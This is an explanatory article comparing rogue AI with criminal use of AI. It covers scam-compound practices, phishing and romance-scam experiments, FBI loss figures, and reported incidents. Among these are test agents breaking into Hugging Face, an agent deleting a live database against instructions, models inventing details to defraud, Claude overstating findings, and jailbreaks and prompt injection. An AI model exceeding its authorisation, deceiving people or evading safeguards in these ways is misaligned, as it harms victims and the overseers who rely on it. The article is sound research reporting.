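# Rogue AI and criminal use of AI: how the two risks compare

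## What is the difference between rogue AI and criminal use of AI?

In criminal use of AI, a person breaks the law with the help of an AI system that does roughly what the person asks. A rogue AI system takes harmful actions that neither its developer nor its user wanted or authorised. Smaller instances of both are on record, but the worst forms are still forecasts. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which risk should get more of their effort.

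In a typical criminal case, a fraudster uses an AI tool to copy the voice of someone the victim trusts, then asks the victim, in that voice, to transfer money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, mentions executives who authorised transfers of millions and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one.

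In a case of rogue AI in July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI systems for hacking skill when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to do this, and nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen, whereas the fraudster wanted the money to move.

### What the terms mean

Specialists usually use the term "misuse", rather than "crime", for a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. One kind is AI-enabled fraud, which is deception for money in which AI writes, speaks, translates, forges or plans some part of the scheme. Other kinds include blackmail, cyberattacks and work on biological weapons. Classifying an act as misuse doesn't establish how much difference the AI made. Impostors were telephoning people long before anyone could copy a voice, and some of today's victims would probably have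 lost their money anyway. The added harm, meaning the harm that would not have happened without AI, can therefore be much smaller than the total harm in which AI played a part.

Whether a case counts as rogue AI depends only on what the system did and whether the people in charge had wanted or authorised it, so a badly worded instruction can be enough to cause one. The word "rogue" is slightly unfortunate because it suggests a machine with a will of its own, which the definition does not require.

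The term "rogue AI" fits AI agents best. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human direction. A chatbot's bad answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent acts directly. Bengio and colleagues point out that this makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage. Any step an agent takes outside the scope its operators gave it is an unauthorised action, whatever the reason. Developers often test agents first in a sandbox, an isolated computer set-up meant to keep the system away from outside networks.

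Loss of control is the severe end of rogue behaviour, where people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose their own authority without any system resisting them. The rogue AI debate is mostly about active loss of control, in which a system does resist.

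Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and also the research that tries to achieve this. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them, which no one had intended. But developers and users can want different things. A system that writes a scam script on request does what its user intends but, if the developer forbids fraud, goes against what its developer intends. Whether better alignment reduces crime therefore depends on whose intentions the system follows when they conflict.

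Safeguards are measures that prevent or detect harmful use or behaviour, such as refusals, filters, account monitoring and limits on access. Users can sometimes get around them by rephrasing a forbidden request or splitting it into small steps. Safeguards are weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output) anyone can download. The developer cannot monitor how people use these models or withdraw them, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards more easily.

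### Two questions that separate the cases

Did a person intend the harm? And could the people responsible have stopped the system?

In the voice-clone scam, the fraudster meant to take the money and could have closed the program at any moment. The Hugging Face break-in is a rogue case because nobody responsible for the agents intended the harm. OpenAI could and did move to contain its agents, so control was not permanently lost, but it did this only after the attack was over. Being able to stop a system does not ensure that anyone will know in time that they should. If no one intended the harm and no one can stop the system, the case is a loss of control.

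The two risks differ mainly in intent. Whether the people responsible can stop the system mainly indicates how serious a rogue case is. "The people responsible" means whoever is running the system. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off a copy on a criminal's computer, but the criminal can, and that copy would not be considered rogue.

Some cases are hard to classify with this test. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its own user's wishes. The agent looks rogue to the user, but the attack counts as misuse because a person intended the harm. Bengio and colleagues raise a harder case, in which someone might deliberately design or instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. That would begin as misuse and could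 end as loss of control, so there is little point in insisting on one label.

A company may negligently release a system that it had every reason to think unsafe, without wanting to harm anyone. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable), one reader takes the post to mean that negligent but unintended events may account for a large part of that risk, perhaps most of it. Such events would fall somewhere between accident and misuse. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, thought the word "accident" already implied blame when applied to a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. On the two-question test, a negligent release that leads to unwanted behaviour counts as rogue AI, because nobody intended the harm. The company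 can still be held responsible, because the test only classifies causes.

### Where fraud and loss of control sit in the official scheme

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover reliability problems and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Fraud therefore falls under malicious use, and loss of control falls under malfunctions. They add that the categories are not exhaustive and can overlap.

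The review has no separate category for rogue AI. It puts agents that do something unwanted but fixable under reliability, along with chatbots that make up facts, and puts agents that nobody can rein in under loss of control. Its conclusion that systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control therefore applies only to the severe cases. That conclusion also rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the incidents of summer 2026.

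*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report from a mostly Chinese group of experts and companies, classifies harms by their impact rather than their cause. It puts fraud and cyberattacks under "Misuse and Criminal Risks". A separate class of catastrophic and existential risks covers both loss of control over highly autonomous systems and the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who might use them. A rogue system and a would-be bioterrorist therefore belong to the same class, because either could do vast damage that is hard to reverse.

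Neither scheme is wrong, because one classifies harm by who or what caused it and the other by how bad it is. Rogue AI and misused AI can each cause small or catastrophic harm, which gives four combinations.

| | Limited harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse: a person intends the harm** | A fraudster clones a voice and obtains a transfer | A group uses AI to help it make and release a dangerous pathogen |
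| **Rogue AI: neither developer nor user wants the harm** | An agent deletes a company's database | AI systems escape human control and people cannot regain it |

The evidence for the four is very uneven. Individual voice-clone scams are well documented, but there is no systematic count of them. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. The database example is also a real case. In July 2025, according to the World Internet Conference, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database although the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform then quickly added protections, including a separation between development and live databases.

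The risk of an AI-assisted pathogen is still a forecast, but some test results support it. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back. A lasting loss of control is even more speculative. The case for it rests on theoretical argument and laboratory experiments, and experts disagree widely about it. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch them first.

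Popular debate usually compares voice-clone scams with a lasting loss of control, and skips large-scale criminal harm and small-scale rogue behaviour. The two cases it compares differ at once in whether anyone meant the harm, how large it is, and how good the evidence is. The argument that scams deserve priority because they are happening now also counts against spending to prevent criminals from using AI to make pathogens. The argument that loss of control deserves priority because it could kill very many people also applies to those pathogens. Both arguments depend very little on whether the AI is rogue, and the disagreement is about how to weigh present harm against possible catastrophe.

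The two risks are easier to compare when the harms are about the same size. Scams and deleted databases can both be counted and priced, at least in principle, so the comparison depends on how often each happens and how much it costs. Comparing the pathogen with the loss of control depends on probabilities that nobody can calculate from past cases. Some harms fall between these extremes. The Hugging Face break-in was worse than one deleted database but far less serious than a lasting loss of control. On the criminal side, a cyberattack on a hospital network would fall between a scam and the pathogen.

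### How the distinction came about

People have worried about machines escaping human control for about as long as computers have existed. Bengio and colleagues trace the concern to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing. It became a research programme much later. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others with setting the field's early technical agenda. That paper was about unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of AI systems, not about criminal use.

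*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) explicitly distinguishes its subject, people who use AI to achieve harmful outcomes, from AI safety research, which deals with unintended harm. It counts as malicious any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This definition is broader than crime because it includes surveillance by governments that have made it legal. The report is based on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017 and the research that followed, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, security firms and OpenAI.

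Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They expected existing attacks to get cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, including impersonation with synthetic speech, as in voice-clone scams, and expected attacks to become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. They complained that work on the social effects of AI had paid more attention to unintentional harms, such as biased algorithms, than to deliberate ones, so the concern that criminal use gets too little attention dates back to at least 2018.

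In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called the division into misuse and accident the prevailing approach and criticized it. They used "accident" for harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, so the term covered much of what people now call rogue AI, along with more ordinary failures such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They objected that both categories focus only on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which includes the incentives and competitive pressures around the technology.

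Their best example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared over-sensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Nobody intended a death, so it is accurate to call it an accident, but that label leaves out most of what one would want to know to prevent another.

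The objection also applies to the two-question test, which covers one harm and one system but not why a company was in such a hurry. Structural risk, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the term, also differs slightly from what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risk. A race that gives each company a reason to skimp on testing is a structural risk, and it can make both rogue AI and misuse more likely. Systemic risks, such as the loss of jobs to automation, are a class of harm separate from rogue AI and misuse.

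In 2023 the debate spread beyond the specialist literature. That spring, prominent researchers and executives signed public statements, one calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems and another naming extinction as a risk of AI. Critics replied with the distraction argument, the claim that concern about a future catastrophe takes attention or resources away from harms that AI causes now. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England listed misuse and problems of control together in their declaration, and also acknowledged human rights, fairness and privacy.

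Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a 2023 dispute between researchers on social harms, such as bias, surveillance and economic harm, and researchers on catastrophic harms, which include both large-scale terrorism and autonomous AI. The dispute therefore did not divide misuse from rogue AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a single field that covers every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI and judges each effort on its merits, partly because the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom politicians treat as an expert. Their list of topics that the field has tended to marginalize includes algorithmic bias, misinformation, privacy, data theft and the concentration of private power, but not ordinary fraud.

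## How do criminals use AI, and what does it change for them?

The most detailed evidence of criminals using AI concerns ordinary fraud, which researchers mostly passed over in their 2023 dispute. Some of this evidence comes from AI developers, who can read what banned users typed. Some comes from people who worked inside scam compounds. These are guarded sites, many of them in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups house workers and often hold them by force. Both groups of sources describe old crimes in which criminals now use AI for particular steps.

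### A romance scam from start to finish

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that scammed young men in Indonesia. OpenAI named it Operation Date Bait and thought the scammers very likely worked from Cambodia. They found their targets through paid advertisements on social media. They used ChatGPT to write the advertisements and draw a logo, but chose the audience themselves, using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts" to reach men who liked luxury. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising, a technique much older than ChatGPT, was a key reason men responded.

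A man who clicked reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked him to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram, a messaging app. No worker had to spend time on him until then, so first contact was the most automated step. OpenAI called this mixture of chatbot and manual work unusual. A more common opening is a text message that seems meant for someone else.

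On Telegram, workers and software both messaged the target. A "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the target to pay for a series of "tasks", such as supporting a chosen woman in a competition.

In romance scams that end in a fake investment, workers write to a victim every day for weeks or months before anyone asks for a large sum. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues first released in December 2025, describes this work based on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did only first contact and trust-building. The interviewers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they spoke to from then on said their operations used ChatGPT daily. A worker pastes in the victim's messages, asks for a reply or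 a more polished tone, and copies the answer back into the chat. For the occasional video call, workers use face-swapping software or bring in a stand-in.

Criminals also use AI to make fake documents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams. Its members used ChatGPT to make images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. A group in the February report posed as lawyers who could recover scam victims' money. It used AI to make a bar association card and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere.

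People kept control of the money. In Date Bait, each task cost more than the one before, and the workers then invented a last fee to collect what they called the "kill". The scammers estimated how much they could take from each target, and ChatGPT put the estimates into daily reports. In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error (about 1,200 dollars; OpenAI's caption gives 12,000, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point). Once a victim had sent all he could, the workers blocked him. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that senior specialists take over when it is time to collect the money, because a mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

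Criminals appear to use AI least for laundering money. It can help them open the accounts they need. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Britain's National Economic Crime Centre warned banks in April 2026 about forged documents and deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice), some of which had got past remote identity checks. But somebody still has to control the accounts, move the money and find accomplices who won't steal it.

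A surprising amount of the AI use is office work. ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and one user asking for tax advice listed their occupation as "scammer". Users in the Poipet network used it to keep records of workers' debts and fines and to translate conversations that appeared to mention detention and escape attempts. They were therefore using AI to help run what looks like forced labour, a harm that isn't counted in totals of scam victims' losses.

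OpenAI's evidence has gaps, some of which the company acknowledges. It consists largely of the scammers' own messages, which suggest that each network was dealing with hundreds of targets and that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses. A developer also sees only its own service and publishes only the cases it caught. It would have no such record of a gang that ran an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI also has an interest in ChatGPT's reputation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* relays the company's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. That ratio doesn't account for the money lost, and a single use by a scammer can cost someone their savings.

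### What cheap conversation does to the economics

Before chatbots, a fraudster could send one crude message to millions of people or spend weeks on a single person. AI makes the personal method cheaper. Suppose a gang has 20,000 dollars to spend. Every figure in the table is invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Invented figures | Mass email | Personal, by hand | Personal, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
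| Cost per target | $0.001 | $20 | $1 |
| Success rate | 1 in 400,000 | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Average loss per victim | $500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Targets for $20,000 | 20 million | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Victims | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Takings | $25,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Profit | $5,000 | $20,000 | $380,000 |
| Loss per victim at which the gang breaks even | $400 | $1,000 | $100 |

The AI in this example is half as persuasive as a human worker, but the gang gets ten times as many victims because it can afford twenty times as many conversations. The last row, the cost per victim (cost per target divided by success rate), may matter more. A personal approach by a human worker loses money unless the average victim pays more than 1,000 dollars. With AI, the threshold falls to 100 dollars, so people with modest savings become worth targeting.

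AI also gives scammers less reason to open with messages that careful people see through. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that an absurd opening message helps a scammer by putting off sceptics, who would take up time and never pay. When AI handles the conversations, sceptics take up almost none of the scammer's time, so the scammer can use an opening that would fool people who are more careful.

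The example exaggerates the gain in two ways. It assumes that the gang can handle any amount of money. If its launderers can cash out only 50 payments, the other 150 victims bring in nothing. It also assumes that human labour is expensive, which isn't true in a compound full of captives. If forced labour cut the cost of working by hand to 2 dollars per target, the gang would reach the same 200 victims without AI. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying a developer for direct access to its models.

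Some criminals avoid paying for AI by stealing access to it. PYMNTS's *The CFO's Guide to LLMjacking* describes thieves who take over companies' AI accounts and resell the access, leaving the companies with charges that can reach six or seven figures.

### Experiments with human targets

Phishing messages trick people into opening a link or giving away information. In 2023, AI was still clearly worse at writing them than a skilled person. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested harmless phishing emails on 112 volunteers. Emails by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, drew clicks from 30 to 44% of recipients. Emails that people designed using a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts drew 69 to 79%, and generic phishing drew 19 to 28%.

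A year later the gap had closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested 101 people with emails tailored to each recipient. Fully automated emails drew clicks from 54%, the same rate as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for the control emails. When a person could correct the AI's work, the rate was 56%. AI matched the experts' results without their hours of work, rather than improving on them. But with only about 25 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and expert emails.

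*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club. Each volunteer received one to three emails, which chatbots had written after researchers got round their safeguards. Meta's chatbot wrote its email even though the request stated the malicious purpose. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. That is far below 54%, but the emails and the recruitment differed, so the figures don't show that older people are harder to fool. The volunteers also received no human-written emails for comparison. None of these experiments measured how much money people lost, and many people who click on a link never go on to pay.

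Romance scams depend on trust built over time, which is harder to test. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to exchange WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners they believed were people, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made typing errors, waited before answering and sent no messages at night. A single line in its instructions was enough to stop it from disclosing that it was an AI.

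Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 22 finished. They rated the AI partner higher than the human one on overall trust, and most sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the humans persuaded 18% (about four). The partners recommended different apps under different pretexts, which could explain part of the gap. The human partners also had much less practice than real scammers.

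The experiment makes it plausible that AI can do the trust-building that takes up most of a scam compound's labour. It is much weaker evidence that people would then hand over their savings, because the favour it tested, installing a free app, is a small one.

### Will a commercial model play the scammer?

A criminal who wants to replace workers with AI needs a model that will go along with the scheme. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested ten current models for the security company F-Secure, using a petty scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. The seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, and another copy of the same model played the buyer, with a personality ranging from gullible to guarded.

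In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), the buyer paid in advance, usually by the third turn. Running both sides of the conversation cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused to play the seller every time, and Meta's Muse stopped to warn the buyer in nearly half of its conversations. The other eight models played the seller almost every time. Guarded buyers, who wanted some sign that the seller was a traceable person, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller played along, but some models made up such a sign. Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, invented a phone number in 16 of those conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

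The 61% doesn't show how real people would behave, because Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and told them they were in a simulation. She doesn't present the rates as comparable to human ones. Her conclusion that willingness, rather than capability, is now the constraint goes further than her test supports, because the test didn't measure capability against human buyers.

It is also unclear how willing the seller was to commit fraud. The instructions told it to get the buyer to send money and to discourage collection in person, but they did not mention a scam or say that the furniture didn't exist. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was therefore not contradicting them when it wrote in its private reasoning, "I do intend to deliver". Still, in 133 conversations the seller recognised a possible scam and took the money anyway. A criminal may not need to trick the model or disable its safeguards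 if an ordinary-sounding job description that doesn't mention the fraud is enough.

Squire's prices seem to conflict with the insiders' remark that captives are cheaper than AI. Much of the difference probably comes from the length of the scam. A delivery-fee scam takes a few messages, whereas a romance scam runs for weeks, and the model has to process the earlier conversation, or a summary of it, with each new reply. The insiders were also talking about 2024 and 2025 prices.

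Models sometimes commit fraud that no one has asked for. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) turned 159 scenarios based on American court cases into tasks for 20 models. The tasks gave the models an opportunity to mislead someone but did not instruct them to do so. The models acted fraudulently in 3.0% of cases when advising a user, 14.7% when drafting a message and 21.4% when acting directly for the user. Telling the models to maximise profit raised these rates, and telling them to obey the law lowered them. If an honest business owner's agent hid an investigation from clients, that would be a small case of rogue AI, although the clients would experience it as fraud.

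Criminals can also exploit the AI that their victims use. Fraudsters copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand that had gone into administration, and in June 2026 a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its shopping answers. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* argues from this case that fraudsters may only need to fool the assistant a person relies on. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. They rebuilt reported scam websites and sent the agents to them with ordinary tasks. The scams deceived the agents in 11 to 35% of cases, depending on the model, and the agents were more likely to make a payment than to give away passwords.

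### Impersonation, sexual blackmail and abusive images

Criminals impersonated company executives by email long before they could copy a voice. In the best-known AI case, in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred more than 25 million dollars after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. A video call had been a sensible way to check a suspicious request, but this one misled the employee.

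In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three men over a much larger scheme. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) puts the alleged thefts at more than $129 million, including almost $7.8 million from two hospital systems. The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026) reports that the men targeted thousands of companies, often starting with an email to the accounts department about a confidential deal. In a follow-up call, AI imitated the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.

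The next part of the alleged scheme used older methods. The fake executive referred the employee to a lawyer, and one of the defendants usually played the British lawyers, reading from a handwritten script. The money went to accounts in nine countries and from there into cryptocurrency. One defendant boasted that he had been laundering money since 1994. If the charges are true, AI made the opening call more convincing, but the gang also needed an actor and an experienced launderer. Nobody can say how much of the 129 million the gang would have stolen using only emails and ordinary telephone calls.

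Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images. INTERPOL (2026) warned in March that criminals now build it into romance and investment scams, often with scripts and AI-generated content. The blackmailer used to need a real picture, which meant hacking an account or coaxing the victim into sending one. AI can produce a fake from an ordinary photograph, so even someone who has never shared an intimate picture can be blackmailed. The FBI warned in 2023 that people were receiving threats over images made this way.

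Making sexual images of children is a crime in many countries even if the maker never contacts anyone. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, has been reporting AI-made examples since 2023. AI comes closer to doing everything after the request in this crime than in any other discussed here. Unlike a fraudster, an offender with a suitable model needs no accomplices, no conversation with a victim and no way to launder money.

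### Intrusion and extortion

The most disputed account of AI-assisted hacking comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In November 2025 it reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations around the world. Anthropic said the Chinese state backed the group. The operators chose the targets and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Claude then looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

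Outside specialists were sceptical. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that normally let other defenders recognise an attack and check the account of it. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Anthropic's own report partly supports the sceptics, because it says that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work. People therefore had to check its results.

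The percentage is also hard to interpret because it is a share of hands-on operations. An AI that tries thousands of small steps will have a large share of those, however much the people contribute. Choosing the targets and building the system around Claude took few steps, but those steps were probably important. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made it much harder to doubt that AI agents can carry out an intrusion, though it doesn't confirm Anthropic's account of what happened in 2025.

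An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Claude helped with the intrusions, analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than 500,000 dollars. This account also relies on the developer's own reporting. If it is accurate, one person did work that would once have taken a team, which is a bigger change than anything in the romance scams.

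### Can an agent run a complete fraud?

In March 2026 INTERPOL claimed that AI agents can plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns by themselves, "from reconnaissance to ransom demands". This may well be technically possible. A delivery-fee scam needs little more than a listing, a short conversation and a payment account. Squire's models managed the conversation, though only with artificial buyers.

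The documented cases do not show criminals automating a whole scam. Date Bait, which OpenAI called semi-automated, used a chatbot for the first exchange and people for the final demands. Gressel and colleagues heard reports of automated first contact, but none of a syndicate automating the whole trust-building stage. Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank, showed some of their software at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), he stressed that the tools suggest replies to a worker and do not automate the scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the criminals it banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it.

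The extortion case of August 2025 comes closest to INTERPOL's description, which mentions ransom and so fits extortion better than a romance scam. Even in that case, a person directed the work. No documented case shows an agent running a fraud entirely alone, but such an agent could escape notice, especially on an open-weight model. The lack of a case is therefore weaker evidence that this hasn't happened than it would be for fraud run from a compound, where there are witnesses.

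INTERPOL says that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. This figure may come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. According to Chainalysis data reported by Inc. Russia, scams with links to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million per operation, against $719,000 for those without, a ratio of 4.45. If so, INTERPOL's figure covers only cryptocurrency scams and measures takings, not profit. The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since large and well-organised gangs are more likely to buy such tools.

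Gressel and colleagues nevertheless expect syndicates to automate most of the conversation as AI gets cheaper, while keeping people for the final theft. Police raids may speed this up, because a compound full of workers is easier to find and harder to move than software.

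## How much harm does criminal use of AI cause, and how reliable are the figures?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public, began counting AI-related complaints separately in 2025. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 of them, with losses of about $893 million. They made up about 2% of that year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

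Those figures cover complaints that mention AI, so the harm AI added could be much smaller or much larger than $893 million. They also can't be compared with earlier years, because the FBI did not track AI in complaints in 2023 or 2024.

### What the FBI counted

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of this gap comes from the kinds of crime involved, so it doesn't show that AI doubles what a criminal can take. The averages in this table are the total losses reported to the FBI divided by the number of complaints.

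| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average AI-related loss | Average loss, all complaints of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5m | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $19.0m | $30,400 | $40,100 |
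| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6m | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | $1,700 | $1,400 |
| All types, including those not listed | 22,364 | $893.3m | $39,900 | $20,700 |

Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of the AI-related losses, and its victims tend to lose large sums with or without AI. In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate a company's email to redirect payments. The average loss was much higher when the complaint mentioned AI, but that average comes from only 135 complaints, so a few very large thefts could have raised it. In romance and technical support scams, complaints that mentioned AI involved smaller losses than usual.

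One can adjust for the mix of crimes by assigning each AI-related complaint the average loss for its type. The complaints that the FBI sorted by type would then total about $667 million in losses. Their actual losses were $799 million, about 20% more. AI might have caused the difference, but people who lose more may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

The breakdown also covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, although under the FBI's rules every complaint has exactly one type. The FBI's total for complaints that involved both AI and cryptocurrency is $659 million in the chapter on AI but $742 million in the chapter on cryptocurrency. Neither discrepancy changes the rough size of the overall total, but both are good reasons to round it.

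Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller uses the cloned voice of a relative and claims to be in trouble. This is less than 1% of the AI-related losses, although it is the scam people usually have in mind when they talk about AI fraud.

People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352.5 million, an average of about $112,000 each. Their share of AI-related losses (39%) is close to their share of all losses (37%). Older people lose more per complaint than younger people when AI is involved, but this is also true of internet crime in general. They filed 14% of the AI-related complaints, compared with 20% of all complaints. Criminals may use AI on them less often, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

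Financial loss is a poor measure of some of these crimes, because a victim can be frightened without paying anything. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, including cases with and without AI. Of these, 11,316 came from people under 20, whose losses averaged about $115.

### Why the count is probably too low

Most victims never contact the FBI. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) estimates that 15 million American adults, or 6%, were victims of financial scams that year, based on a survey of more than 5,100 adults carried out with the Stop Scams Alliance. The estimated losses are more than three times the total reported to the FBI, although the FBI's total also includes losses by businesses. But 6% of the survey sample is only about 300 people, and a few very large losses among them could change the national estimate by billions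 of dollars.

Companies also underreport fraud. The UK government's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* warns that its business figures cover only crimes firms could detect and were willing to disclose. It says the true number is likely to be higher, and that some individuals may not know they have been defrauded.

Even victims who know they were defrauded may not know that the criminal used AI. Someone who has exchanged messages with a supposed girlfriend for two months can't tell which ones ChatGPT polished. Romance scams offer the clearest sign that the FBI is missing cases that involved AI. Only 2% of reported romance scam losses came from complaints that mentioned AI, yet all 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said that their operations used ChatGPT every day. Those insiders aren't a random sample of the world's scammers, but their accounts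 are hard to reconcile with the 2% figure.

The FBI also thinks that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. It cites the gap between AI-related investment losses of $632 million and total investment losses of more than $8 billion. The same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI, so it is weaker evidence than the FBI suggests. The insiders' testimony supports the FBI's conclusion better than these figures do.

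If the insiders are typical, the undercount is very large. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. The FBI attributes this fraud largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use forced labour, the kind of operation the insiders described. AI may therefore have played some part in several billion dollars of reported losses, most of it in complaints that don't mention AI.

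### Why it may still overstate the added harm

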